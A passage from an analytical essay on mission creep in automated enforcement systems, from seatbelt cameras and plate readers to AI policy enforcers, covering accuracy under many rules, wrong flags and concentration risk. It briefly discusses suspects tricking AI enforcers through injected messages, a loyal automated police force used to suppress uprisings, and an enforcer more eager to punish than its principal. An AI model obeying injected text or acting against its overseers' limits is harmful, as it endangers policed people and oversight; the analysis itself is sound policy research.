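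The offence rate then fell. The government claimed a 60 percent drop in offences after a year, without saying which periods it was comparing. The Parkes Champion-Post, a local newspaper, later quoted Josh Murray, the head of the transport department, as saying that just under one vehicle in 1,300 had somebody breaking seatbelt law in 2025. That is a fall of a little under half from the one in 700 of the first three weeks. Illegal phone use fell to about one vehicle in 1,200, from as many as one in 400 when camera enforcement began.

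It is harder to tell whether the added task saved lives. The government counted 36 deaths of people not wearing seatbelts on the state's roads in 2023, 34 in 2024, and 11 in about the first seven months of 2025. The last figure is encouraging, but numbers this small can vary a lot by chance.

The state expanded the network again on 1 March 2026, when its ten transportable cameras became able to check both directions of traffic, instead of one, on roads with one lane each way. The change added no offences or cameras. Murray said the programme had aimed from the start to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average, and that the number of registered vehicles had since risen from 6.7 million to 7.5 million. At the higher number, the 140 million checks in the first year of seatbelt enforcement would come to fewer than 19 per vehicle. The programme therefore needed more capacity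 just to meet its original target, so the 2026 change is not mission creep.

### What the extra task cost

The ministers' announcements gave no cost for the seatbelt change, and Stephan and Allen estimated only its benefits, so the available evidence on cost is indirect. The NSW Government's *Safety in focus as seatbelt cameras go live in 2024* (2023) said that preparing the existing cameras would take around six months, during which the government would run a publicity campaign. In *NSW Strengthens Road Safety Efforts with New Seatbelt Detection* (2024), the supplier, Acusensus, describes the change as an expansion of its existing system. So the state paid for some adaptation, testing and advertising, but not for a second network.

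Spending elsewhere in Australia suggests what a network might have cost. Victoria's government committed about A$34 million over five years to new cameras that detect both phone and seatbelt offences, according to a speech by a member of the state's parliament (Theophanous, *Road Safety Legislation Amendment Bill 2022*). Acusensus (2025) announced a contract with Western Australia for fixed freeway cameras that will detect six kinds of offence, including speeding, phone use, missing seatbelts and unlicensed vehicles. The contract is initially worth A$8.7 million over five years, an average of about A$290,000 a year for each kind of offence. The sixth kind probably cost much less than the first, since the cameras detect all six at the same sites.

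These figures also suggest that low marginal cost was not the only reason for the change in New South Wales. Even if the state had spent Victoria's A$34 million on a separate seatbelt network, the modelled benefit would have been at least four times the cost. Most of that benefit is the value the state places on avoiding death and injury, not money it would receive, and New South Wales might have needed a bigger network than Victoria's. Still, if the government trusted the modelling, it had a good reason to add seatbelt cameras at either price. Existing cameras made the change easier and faster, and they largely determined which body got the job.

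The state also collects money from seatbelt fines, which go into a Community Road Safety Fund under the NSW act and pay for further road safety programmes. The fines came to more than A$50 million in the first year, which must have been far more than the cost of adapting the cameras, unless that cost was much higher than contracts elsewhere suggest. The fund gives road safety officials a financial interest in adding offences, especially as drivers learn to avoid the existing ones. However, the published reasons for the change are all about deaths and injuries, so it is unclear whether the money influenced anyone.

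Road cameras are a poor guide to a system that stops bioweapons partly because they collect fines, while an enforcer that collects none would have to pay for each added task out of its budget. The forecasting error is more likely to recur in such a system. The state greatly underestimated the flagged share $f$ in the formula for the cost of a rule, $K = F + n(r + fa)$, even though seatbelt law was decades old and the cameras had been tested on real traffic. A principal adding an unfamiliar rule would know even less about $f$ in advance.

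Like New South Wales, the Australian Capital Territory gave its phone cameras a second offence to enforce. It extended its three portable and two fixed cameras to seatbelts on 3 November 2025, after a unanimous vote in its assembly, according to CarExplore's *ACT drivers warned of upgraded cameras* (2025). Queensland provided for both offences from the start. Queensland Parliament's *Inquiry Details* lists a 2020 bill to allow cameras to enforce seatbelt and phone offences together. Victoria also started with both, and Western Australia started with six offences. These three states gave their cameras more tasks at the outset, much as UN peacekeeping mandates grew from one mission to the next. A study that counted only tasks added to existing systems would miss this growth.

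### Number-plate readers in the United States

In New South Wales, ministers announced the added task, Parliament voted on it, and a committee published its objections. Number-plate readers sold by Flock Safety, a private American company, gained new uses with much less formality. The cameras record passing vehicles, and police can search the records to find, for example, a stolen car. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six AI systems in six countries based on published documents and reporting, says that Flock's cameras operate in over 6,000 cities and connect to state and national databases, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

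Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police forces, and each customer owns the data its cameras collect. Informal agreements between these private owners and law enforcement officials have given federal agencies a way around state laws on license plate data and restrictions in federal contracts. The private owners get no legal or ethical training and usually face weaker oversight than police do. A new use begins when somebody with access to the data runs a search for a new purpose, or lets somebody else do so, and the only extra effort is the few minutes the search takes. No single person or organization decides to add new uses.

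Police who search Flock's data must record their reason. Investigators found that officers often wrote something vague, so auditors could not tell what the searches were for. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. This makes mission creep in such a network hard to measure, since the only record of a search's purpose is what the officer wrote.

Immigration enforcement is the best-known new use. Illinois restricts the sharing of licence-plate data for this purpose, but in August 2025 its Secretary of State announced that an audit had found Flock giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. Cities including Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their contracts with the company that year. Each city could withdraw only its own cameras. *From Democracies to Autocracies* argues that a fragmented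 network like this is harder to dismantle because nobody has the authority to dismantle all of it.

A contrasting case in the same study is Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, which the central authorities control. Officials presented it as a modern way to pay fares. According to reports the study cites, by 2022 police had used it to identify 141 residents whom they detained for taking part in protests, and many past protesters said police had arrested them ahead of major holidays. Sfera could recognise faces from the start, so this use needed little new technology. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement bodies from its limits, which also kept legal barriers low.

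Sfera is strong evidence that a government can turn a convenience into a tool for political policing. It is weaker evidence that the low cost of adding tasks leads to expansion, because the Russian state had a powerful motive and would probably have found another way to identify protesters without the metro cameras. The authorities may also have intended the policing use all along, in which case the system gained no new task and the public had been given an incomplete description of it.

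### Scanning private photos and messages

Apple gave up a planned automated enforcer partly because others might want to add tasks to it. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would calculate a kind of digital fingerprint for each photo, without interpreting the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints on the list. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches.

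With this design, detecting a new kind of forbidden image would require little more than adding its fingerprints to the database. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments would demand such additions, for example to find political material. Apple at first said it would refuse such demands, but it put the plan on hold after a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

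In August 2023 Apple explained the decision to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that wanted it to resume the plan. It said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of other kinds of content. Apple thus came to share part of its critics' argument. Since the system never ran, nobody can know whether those demands would have come or whether Apple could have resisted them. The case shows only that a company able to build an enforcer counted the risk of added tasks as a reason not to build one.

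In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would allow authorities to order messaging and hosting services to detect child abuse material and attempts to groom children. Two months later, officials from Europol, the EU's police agency, met the Commission and suggested that other areas of crime would also benefit from detection, according to minutes that journalists later obtained. The suggestion came before any scanning order existed, so it can't have been a response to a system that already worked well. Europol would have been one of the main users of the results, which makes this an example of supply-driven creep at the planning stage.

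The Commission's proposal stayed limited to child abuse. Several governments, privacy regulators and cryptographers strongly opposed it, mostly because orders to scan encrypted messages would weaken encryption for everyone. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped the compulsory orders and let companies choose whether to scan.

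## Which costs rise as the list of tasks grows?

New South Wales could use its existing cameras when it added seatbelt fines. But an enforcer's other costs can grow with every task, including wrong verdicts, the people who check verdicts, tests, access to data and computing power. Step 3 of the argument from low cost requires all of these to stay small. Who bears them also matters, because the principal has little reason to stop adding tasks if the costs fall on somebody else.

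### Accuracy under several rules

An enforcer that applies ten rules can make up to ten errors on each case. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched the reference labels. The larger of the policy-reading models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3 percent, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2 percent, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2 percent.

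These scores do not by themselves show that rules interfere with one another. If a model applies each rule correctly with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ rules right with probability $p^n$. At 95 percent per rule, it gets all ten of ten rules right only about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10}$), even though no rule has become harder to apply.

| Rules on the list | All correct at 95% per rule | At 99% | At 99.9% |
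|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |

OpenAI does not say how many policies it supplied. Fifteen independent policies at 95 percent each would give 46.3 percent, and so would five at about 86 percent. The training that turned gpt-oss-120b into the safeguard model raised its score on this test from 32.5 percent, a far bigger gain than the 2.5 points or so on tests with one policy. But with fifteen policies, a rise from about 93 to 95 percent on each would produce the whole gain. (Real errors are probably not independent, since a confusing post may mislead a model about several rules together. That would raise the joint score above $p^n$.)

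### Do rules interfere with one another?

Rules interfere if a model gets worse at applying one of them because others are present. Most experiments on this ask a model to write something while obeying a growing number of instructions. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models between one and ten instructions, such as a length limit or a required word, and kept the writing task the same. In one comparison, 57.4 percent of answers obeyed every instruction when there were five, and 21.3 percent did when there were ten. If errors were independent and the instructions equally hard, doubling the list would square the share, which gives 33 percent. The actual share was lower, so there was probably some interference.

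Eliav (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked newer models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8 percent of its essays with ten rules, 23.8 percent with forty, and none with eighty. If its error rate per rule had stayed the same as with ten rules, it would have obeyed all forty in about 77 percent of essays. That estimate is, if anything, too low, because the shorter lists had a larger share of difficult rules. The other four models obeyed all eighty rules in 0 to 2 percent of their essays.

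IFScale, a 2025 test, gave models up to 500 instructions, each to include a certain word in a business report. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of such work, reports that the best of the 20 models tested followed 68 percent of the 500, and that on long lists models mostly failed by leaving instructions out. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same business reports and found that 24 model configurations followed between 6.7 and 68.9 percent of the instructions. An enforcer that failed in the same way would miss breaches, and nobody would complain about the ones it missed.

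Writing is probably a harder test than judging, because the same essay has to satisfy every rule. A word limit, for example, leaves less room for a long list of required words, whereas a verdict on one rule need not restrict the verdict on another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judging by pairing each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three written policies and asking models to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules each, the next about 29 with exceptions and conditions, and the hardest about 33 written in terms of invented concepts. GPT-5.5 named the exact set in 54.0, 35.3 and 12.9 percent of cases. The rules became more complex as their number rose, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to the longer list alone. If errors on each rule were independent, the 54 percent score on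 the easiest policies would correspond to about 96 percent accuracy per rule.

Averaged over the three levels, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set in 13.6 percent of cases when it read the whole policy and 32.3 percent when it judged each rule separately. GPT-5.5 improved only from 34.9 to 37.1 percent, and on the easiest policies it did better with the whole list. A long list therefore seems to reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly, though these results predate GPT-5.6 and other newer models. In the one-rule test, the researchers had already arranged the relevant parts of the policy for the model, which somebody would have to do for a real policy.

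Interference can also change verdicts without making them much worse. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on criteria judged alone with its verdicts on the same criteria judged in a longer list. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts both ways on every criterion for only 36 percent of the medical conversations tested. On a set of science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average shift grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Yet on the medical set, its agreement with GPT-4.1, the reference model, was 83.0 percent for criteria judged alone and 81.5 percent for criteria judged together. An enforcer's decision to flag somebody under an old rule could therefore depend on which new rules the principal has added.

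Extra training removed most of the effect in the smaller Qwen3-8B. An operator can also avoid it by judging each rule in a separate call, which need not cost much more. The earlier example had a 500-token policy, a 250-token item and 250 tokens of reasoning, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Ten separate calls per item cost 10 × $175 = $1,750 per million items. One call with all ten policies reads the item only once, but if the model still reasons about every rule, it costs $525 for reading and $1,000 for writing, or $1,525 in total. Separate calls then cost about 15 percent more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) likewise reports that using one request per criterion raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

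Better models and a little more money will probably remove most of the interference. Independent errors will still add up, but they will be minor if accuracy per rule approaches 99.9 percent. The model's capacity therefore gives a principal no strong reason to stop at ten rules.

### Wrong flags and the people who check them

The seatbelt cameras in New South Wales checked 8.3 million vehicles in their first 21 days. If, for illustration, the software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them for one offence, it would produce 8,300 wrong flags. Each further offence it checked for at the same error rate would add about 8,300 more, so ten offences would produce about 83,000 in three weeks.

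The number of wrong flags depends on how many innocent vehicles pass the cameras, so it is about the same for a rare offence as for a common one. The state issued about 11,400 seatbelt penalties in those 21 days. If there had also been 8,300 wrong flags, about 42 percent of all flags would have been mistakes. If only one vehicle in 100,000 had broken the rule, there would have been 83 real offences, and 99 percent of the flags would have been mistakes. A catastrophic act on a narrow list would be rarer still, so nearly every flag for it would be a mistake.

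Somebody has to look at those flags even if detection costs nothing. The hours of human work are

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i f_i h_i$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ and $f_i$ are the cases checked and the share flagged for task $i$, as in the earlier cost formula, and $h_i$ is the average time that people spend on a flagged case, including any appeal. The formula has no term for the cost of detection, and every added task that produces flags makes $H$ larger.

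Whether this restrains a government depends mostly on $h_i$. If the authorised reviewers in New South Wales take 30 seconds per image, 8,300 wrong flags take about 69 hours, which one reviewer could finish well within the three weeks. A government is unlikely to give up a new offence to save that much time. A flag about a possible weapons laboratory would take much longer to settle. If each took an investigator one working day, 8,300 of them would occupy about 33 investigators for a year.

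A threshold like the 30 matches in Apple's abandoned photo scanner also reduces the amount of review, but it works only against repeat offenders. It would not help against somebody who released a virus once.

A principal could also have a second AI model check the first, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison covered 5,003 judgments that people had also made, mostly about essays and chatbot answers. When a decision model was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its error more than 85 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. If a second check upheld 85 percent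 of the 8,300 wrong flags, about 7,000 would remain. Camera images may be different, but the result makes it risky to assume that two models are much safer than one.

Better models should lower the share of wrong flags, so the cost of wrong flags will probably fall for any given task. The total cost may not fall, since a principal could use the saving to check more cases or add more offences.

### Testing the rules that are already there

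Each new rule needs its own labelled cases and may also interfere with the old rules. A careful operator who keeps all rules in one prompt would therefore repeat every old test after each addition. Building a list of twenty rules this way takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tests instead of 20. But the repeated tests can reuse the old labels, so they take computing time but little human work, and running each rule in a separate call would make most of them unnecessary.

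Rules that depend on one another are harder to deal with. A rule against making toxins might conflict with a rule that protects vaccine research, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. Ten rules form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and somebody has to check them for conflicts, even though most pairs will be unrelated. In SafePyramid, most models' errors on policies with exceptions came from the exceptions. A model would often notice a phrase that seemed to trigger an exception but miss context showing that the exception did not apply. Testers would therefore need cases for each combination that matters, as well as for each rule.

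AI systems could help find such conflicts but would lack the authority to settle them, so the principal will still have to do some of this work however good the models become. This may be the closest an AI enforcer comes to the divided effort of a human agency with too many goals.

### Access to data and the power to act

A new task often requires records and powers that the enforcer does not yet have. An AI system uses such powers through software tools, each for a specific action such as searching a register or freezing an account. Large sets of tools can slow a system down and make it less reliable. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens in some models, and one model then needed over 100 seconds to respond. As the tool set grew, the share of cases in which the model called no tool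 rose from 8 to 19 percent.

The system can instead search a library for the right tool, but *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, because similar tools crowded out the correct one. Newer models seem to handle large sets of tools better. In *MCPVerse* (2025), three recent models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, did better with a larger set. The rest did worse, some only because their providers capped the number of tools.

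Better models will not remove the risk of giving one system access to everything. Suppose an outsider has a 1 percent chance each year of taking control of any given enforcement body. If five separate bodies each do one task and their failures are independent, the chance of losing at least one in a year is about 4.9 percent, but the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion. If a single body does all five tasks, the chance of losing all of them is 1 percent. The expected number of lost tasks per year is 0.05 either way, so a government that compared averages would see no added risk from combining the tasks. The single body would probably also be a more tempting target, which would push its risk above 1 percent.

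Such a risk can grow with each cheap new use, as the risk of identity theft did with new uses of Social Security numbers. Little of the cost of identity theft would have appeared in the budget of any single agency that adopted the numbers.

Suspects write part of what an AI enforcer reads, so they can also try to trick it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could get its models to say "access granted" when their standing instructions forbade it. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 72.8 percent of these tests and the smaller one 51.2 percent, and both did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from. These results may overstate the weakness, since OpenAI does not recommend these models for conversation and getting a model to say a phrase is easier than getting it to reverse a verdict. Later models may well be harder to trick. Still, each added task gives the enforcer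 more material from people with a reason to deceive it, and each added power increases the damage if one of them succeeds.

### Computing power with other uses

The earlier estimates assume that a principal buys computing power at market prices. An enforcer that has to run on its own secure chips may not be able to get more at short notice, so a new task could displace other work. Safety reasoning already uses a good deal of OpenAI's computing power. To avoid making users wait, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes later if it finds something unsafe. Intervening later would not be enough for an enforcer that had to stop a shipment before it left.

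Complicated lists also need more computation per case. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 gained little from extra reasoning when the rules were independent. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting tested to the highest raised its matching score by 5.5 points when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when they used invented concepts.

Small specialised models, however, can cost less to run. The language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two decision models, and were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that takes 22.5 milliseconds per case to judge compliance with a policy. At that speed, one copy would need about 52 hours for 8.3 million cases. Its accuracy of 90.1 percent is too low for screening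 on that scale, but such a model could pick out cases for a stronger model to review.

If most of the enforcer's chips sit idle until an emergency, as in Bostrom's standby version of the Panopticon, the added tasks would compete with the original one only during an emergency, and the principal could arrange in advance to suspend them. Cheaper chips and better models will lower the cost of a verdict, but they may also make the chips more valuable for other work, such as research, so it is hard to say whether the cost of using them for enforcement will fall.

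### Who bears the costs

| Cost | What the principal bears | What the people policed bear |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Missed breaches, and the price of more careful checks | Wrong flags, and verdicts that shift when the list changes |
| Review and appeals | Wages of reviewers and investigators, court time | Time, legal fees, and penalties that they do not contest |
| Testing | Labelling, and decisions about conflicting rules | Errors that nobody tested for |
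| Access | Security, and the loss of its own systems | Lost privacy and stolen records |
| Computing power | Chips, electricity and other work forgone | Almost nothing directly |

The costs in the last column do not restrain the principal unless something makes the principal bear them, such as an election, a lawsuit or a refund. That pressure can be weak even when the people policed are voters. In New South Wales, legislators left the burden of proof on drivers after their own committee had raised the problem, and they also removed the warning period. An enforcer that answered to a few great powers would impose costs on people in other countries who have no vote in those powers' elections.

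Some errors bring in money. If reviewers in New South Wales wrongly approved one in twenty of the 8,300 mistaken flags, the state would issue 415 wrongful fines of A$410 each, about A$170,000 in total. Every driver who paid without contesting would add to the road safety fund, and in the state's accounts those payments would look the same as fines from real offenders.

Better models mostly reduce costs that the principal bears, such as adapting the system and running it. The danger of concentrated access is likely to remain, and much of it falls on the people whose records the enforcer holds. As models improve, the principal's costs for a new task could therefore fall much faster than the task's total cost. Human review is the main exception because the principal keeps paying for it, but the principal also decides how much to do. If reviewers spent 10 seconds on each image instead of 30,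 the 69 hours of review would fall to 23, and drivers would suffer from any mistakes the reviewers then missed.

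## Does low cost make expansion more likely for an AI enforcer than for any human agency?

If better models mainly cut the costs that a principal pays, principals should find more tasks worth assigning. Suppose a government has 200 possible tasks, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 200 to it. Assigning any of them to an existing human agency costs 60, covering wages, equipment, extra supervision and divided attention. The government gains from adding the 140 tasks worth more than 60. If an AI enforcer could take on each task for 1, the government would gain from adding 199. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the comparison.

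### Why the answer might be yes

The 59 extra tasks are all minor, worth between 2 and 60. A human agency would have received the valuable tasks anyway, so low cost matters most for duties that nobody would otherwise assign. Kolt suggests that AI agents might, for example, look for fraud in public payments, tax evasion, and traffic offences on CCTV. At present the authorities catch only some offenders, because people and organisations have limited time. AI agents could allow what Kolt calls "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and penalise even the most minor offences.

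A tight budget also stops an agency's list of tasks from growing, and low cost removes that limit. A human agency with a budget of 600 can perform ten tasks at 60 each. To add an eleventh, it must drop one of the ten or do all of them worse, so people who depend on the old tasks have a reason to oppose the new one. At a cost of 1 per task, the same budget would pay for 600 tasks, three times as many as the government has thought of, so those people would lose nothing when a new task was added.

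Human agencies also sometimes refuse or neglect work, which an obedient AI would not do. Refusal matters most for bodies that use force. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could escape this limit with a completely loyal automated army and police force that suppressed uprisings. A government may be unable to get conscripts to fire on peaceful crowds, for example, at any price, but could easily order such a force to do it.

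### Founding a new enforcer also becomes cheap

These reasons suggest that governments would enforce more rules, but they don't show that a single body would enforce them all. AI also makes it cheaper to set up a separate enforcer for each task. Suppose that a new human agency costs 170 to found and a new AI enforcer costs 6.

| | Human agency | AI enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one task to an existing body | 60 | 1 |
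| Founding a new body for that task | 170 | 6 |
| Saving from using the existing body | 110 | 5 |
| Tasks worth adding to an existing body | 140 | 199 |
| Tasks worth founding a new body for | 30 | 194 |

With human agencies, 110 of the 140 worthwhile tasks are worth doing only if an existing agency can take them on. The government would not found a new agency for a task worth 100, so it either extends an old one or leaves the task undone. With AI, only five tasks depend on an existing enforcer. For the other 194, the government can choose between one enforcer and many, and the choice changes its spending by only 5 per task.

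Founding an AI enforcer still costs six times as much as extending one, whereas founding a human agency costs less than three times as much as extending one. This ratio matters to a government that is short of money, since 60 units would pay for 60 extensions but only ten new AI enforcers. But few governments would be short enough of money for this to matter, because founding all 194 worthwhile AI enforcers would cost 1,164 units, slightly less than founding seven human agencies.

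Some costs that rise with the number of tasks make little difference to the choice between extending an existing body and founding a new one. If people had to check flagged cases at a cost of 20 per task, extending an AI enforcer would cost 21 and founding a new one 26. Fewer tasks would be worthwhile, but extending would still save 5. Costs that come from combining tasks, such as the danger of one break-in exposing everything, do make extending less attractive. If combining two tasks added 10 to the expected damage from hackers, a government with human agencies would still combine them to save 110. A government with AI enforcers would lose by combining them, because it would save only 5.

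Governments already create new agencies even though they must pay human staff. Ting cites a count of 246 agencies that the US Congress established between 1924 and 1973, about five a year, and Congress also gave many new tasks to existing agencies. In the study that Lee cites, nearly 80 percent of new tasks went to existing agencies. If Congress extends existing agencies mainly to save money, that share should fall as new agencies become cheaper to create. If the share stays high, cost was probably never the main reason.

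### Many separate AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a world in which separate enforcers would be a natural arrangement. He argues against assuming that advanced AI will be a single general agent. It could instead be a large collection of task-focused systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services, that together could do anything such an agent could. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection's range could keep expanding while each service stayed narrow.

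Drexler writes about AI development in general, but the idea also applies to enforcement. A government that wanted to police tax fraud would order a new service with its own data and powers, without changing the system that detects engineered viruses. Drexler also sees a safety benefit, because independent systems can review and test one another's work.

Critics objected that building many differentiated systems would cost too much. Drexler replied that developers already make broad systems by combining narrow parts, such as vision and planning in a self-driving car. Since 2019, though, the leading companies have mostly trained a few large general models that customers use for many purposes. Relying on a few models need not produce a single enforcer, since two ministries can run the same model with different written policies.

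Drexler's account of training also suggests that training costs give an existing enforcer little advantage. When $N$ self-driving cars share one training programme, the cost per car is $1/N$ of the total, and the same would be true of enforcers. If a model cost 1,000 to train and had 1,000 equal uses, the training cost per use would be 1, whether one ministry had all the uses or 1,000 separate bodies had one each.

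But enforcers that share a model are less independent than they look. Kolt expects most legal AI agents to run on a few base models, so agents that seem different may behave in highly correlated ways. Kolt also warns that the companies that develop the agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others. If one company supplied ten enforcers with a few tasks each, a single change to the shared model could alter all ten.

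Shared errors also reduce the value of a backup. Ting describes an older theory that governments should give the same task to more than one agency as insurance against failure. In the example, a backup human agency costs 170 and a backup AI enforcer costs 6. If each enforcer missed 10 percent of breaches independently, the pair would miss 1 percent. But if the second repeated 85 percent of the first one's mistakes, about the rate Rao and Callison-Burch found when one model checked another, the pair would still miss 8.5 percent.

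Using separate enforcers doesn't necessarily reduce enforcement. A driver caught by ten small systems pays the same fines as a driver caught by one large system, and a government that controls all ten can still combine their data. But separation keeps any single body from gradually gaining powers its founders never meant it to have.

### What would still concentrate tasks

The founding cost of 6 depends on a newcomer being able to rent or copy nearly everything it needs. This is plausible for software and usually for computing power. A government can rent chips for a text-screening service as easily as for an existing enforcer, though it may not be able to rent enough to analyse video of a whole population. Sensors, legal authority and force are harder to copy.

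Suppose a new task needs sensors worth 40 that the existing enforcer already owns. Founding a new enforcer then costs 46 instead of 6, and extending the existing one saves 45 instead of 5. A principal could reduce this difference by making the existing enforcer share its data with the new one.

Enforcing different rules on AI development, for example, can require the same equipment. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, finds that halting AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as slowing it or steering it. A state that wants developers to use certain safety techniques, or to proceed more carefully with some kinds of research, must be able to monitor AI training within its borders. An enforcer that already monitored training for a halt could take on these tasks at very little cost. However, rules that rely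 on legal liability, or on companies reporting how they follow their own safety frameworks, may not need such monitoring. Shared sensors would therefore tend to expand an enforcer's work into tasks close to its original one, and would help much less with enforcing a rule on tax fraud.

Within one country, a legislature can fairly easily give legal authority to a new body or an old one, but authority between countries depends on trust. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it is extremely difficult at present to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with enforcement. States would have good reason to bring their next problem to an inspectorate that had already won this trust, because a new body could not buy it. But they might trust the inspectorate only because it had few tasks, and each new task could reduce that trust.

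The same work proposes getting around the problem with devices added to AI chips. These would act as the trusted third party, so that states could verify and enforce agreements without revealing secrets to one another. Their enclosures would have to resist tampering even by highly motivated states. If the devices worked, states could add some rules about AI without handing enforcement to an inspectorate, though the devices could enforce only rules about what the chips do.

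Force is the most concentrated resource, because most governments allow only a few bodies to use it. Other agencies call the police when they need to enter a building or arrest somebody. Dozens of small AI services could each detect one offence and send their cases to the same armed enforcer, whose work would grow with every new service even if it never detected anything new itself. Dividing detection among separate services would therefore do little to limit an AI enforcer whose main strength was its ability to intervene.

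### When the enforcer forbids rivals

The objection from separate enforcers fails for some proposed enforcers, which exist to stop anybody else from running comparable AI. A government could not then set up a second body for a task that needed such AI, however little the body cost to build. It would have to give the task to the existing enforcer or leave it undone. For a task worth 150, the existing enforcer would bring a net gain of 149 and leaving the task undone would bring nothing, so the advantage of using the existing enforcer would be 149 instead of 5.

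How often an enforcer is the only place to send a difficult task depends on what it forbids. The night watchman described earlier would stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that was not aligned to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses a similar "Monopoly Strategy", in which one government-led project seeks exclusive control of advanced AI, but recommends a multipolar strategy based on deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. If several powers kept comparable AI under that strategy, no enforcer would be the only option.

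A treaty that restricts AI development need not give its enforcers a monopoly on tasks, which would require both a ban on rivals and an enforcer that is allowed to have what it forbids to others. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limit of $10^{24}$ operations applies to new training, and existing AI stays in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model behind the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Nobody could lawfully train another model on that scale, but any ministry could still download this one and give it a policy to apply. The draft also makes exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Because the treaty restricts everybody's AI, its enforcers would not have a better system than others have.

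The night watchman's ban covers only AI that is not aligned to the night watchman, so a principal could presumably found a second powerful body that was aligned to it. The night watchman would then have to keep checking that this body really was aligned. Its own list of tasks would still grow, because it would now include supervising other enforcers.

A ban on rivals can also serve new purposes without any new detection work. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may want to keep restrictions until they have dealt with problems such as unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. They also expect some people to support a halt for reasons other than the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals. An enforcer created to protect against superintelligence could therefore stay in place to limit unemployment, at almost no extra cost per year.

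### An enforcer with no aims of its own

Ting's reasons for combining or separating tasks depend on officials and the legislature wanting different things. If an AI enforcer had no preferences of its own, not even for the spare money that Ting's officials keep, the legislature could tell it how hard to work on each task. In the earlier example, where each task had $m = 1$, the legislature would order a success probability of 0.5 for each. Each task would cost 0.25 and bring a net gain of 0.25, for a total of 0.5 whether one enforcer did both tasks or two did one each. The legislature's net gain was at most 0.4375 when it put the tasks in separate agencies run by human officials with strong preferences about them.

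An AI that did not want money would need no rewards either, so the advantage of linking rewards within a single agency would also disappear. Without these strategic reasons, the choice for an obedient AI depends almost entirely on the efficiency gain that Ting left out of his model. In the example, that gain is 5, minus any trouble the combination causes. A government could easily decide either way on such a small difference.

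The strategic reasons for separate bodies apply again if the AI has aims of its own or if, as is likely, the people who run it have preferences about how it works. Ting's model would favour separate bodies for an AI that was more eager than its principal to punish offenders. Another reason doesn't depend on the enforcer. Ting cites the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that a winning coalition may put a task in a friendly department, or in an independent commission, to protect it from later opponents. A party that expected to lose the next election might do the same with an AI enforcer, even if a separate body cost more.

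### Opponents, divided principals and limited demand

Low cost does not win over people who object to a task for other reasons, but existing resources can let the task go ahead despite their objections. *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* (Foarta 2022) describes an example from the financial crisis. In December 2008, a proposed rescue of Detroit's carmakers failed to pass the US Senate. The president then redirected money to the carmakers from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the government's bailout fund, which was effectively at his discretion.

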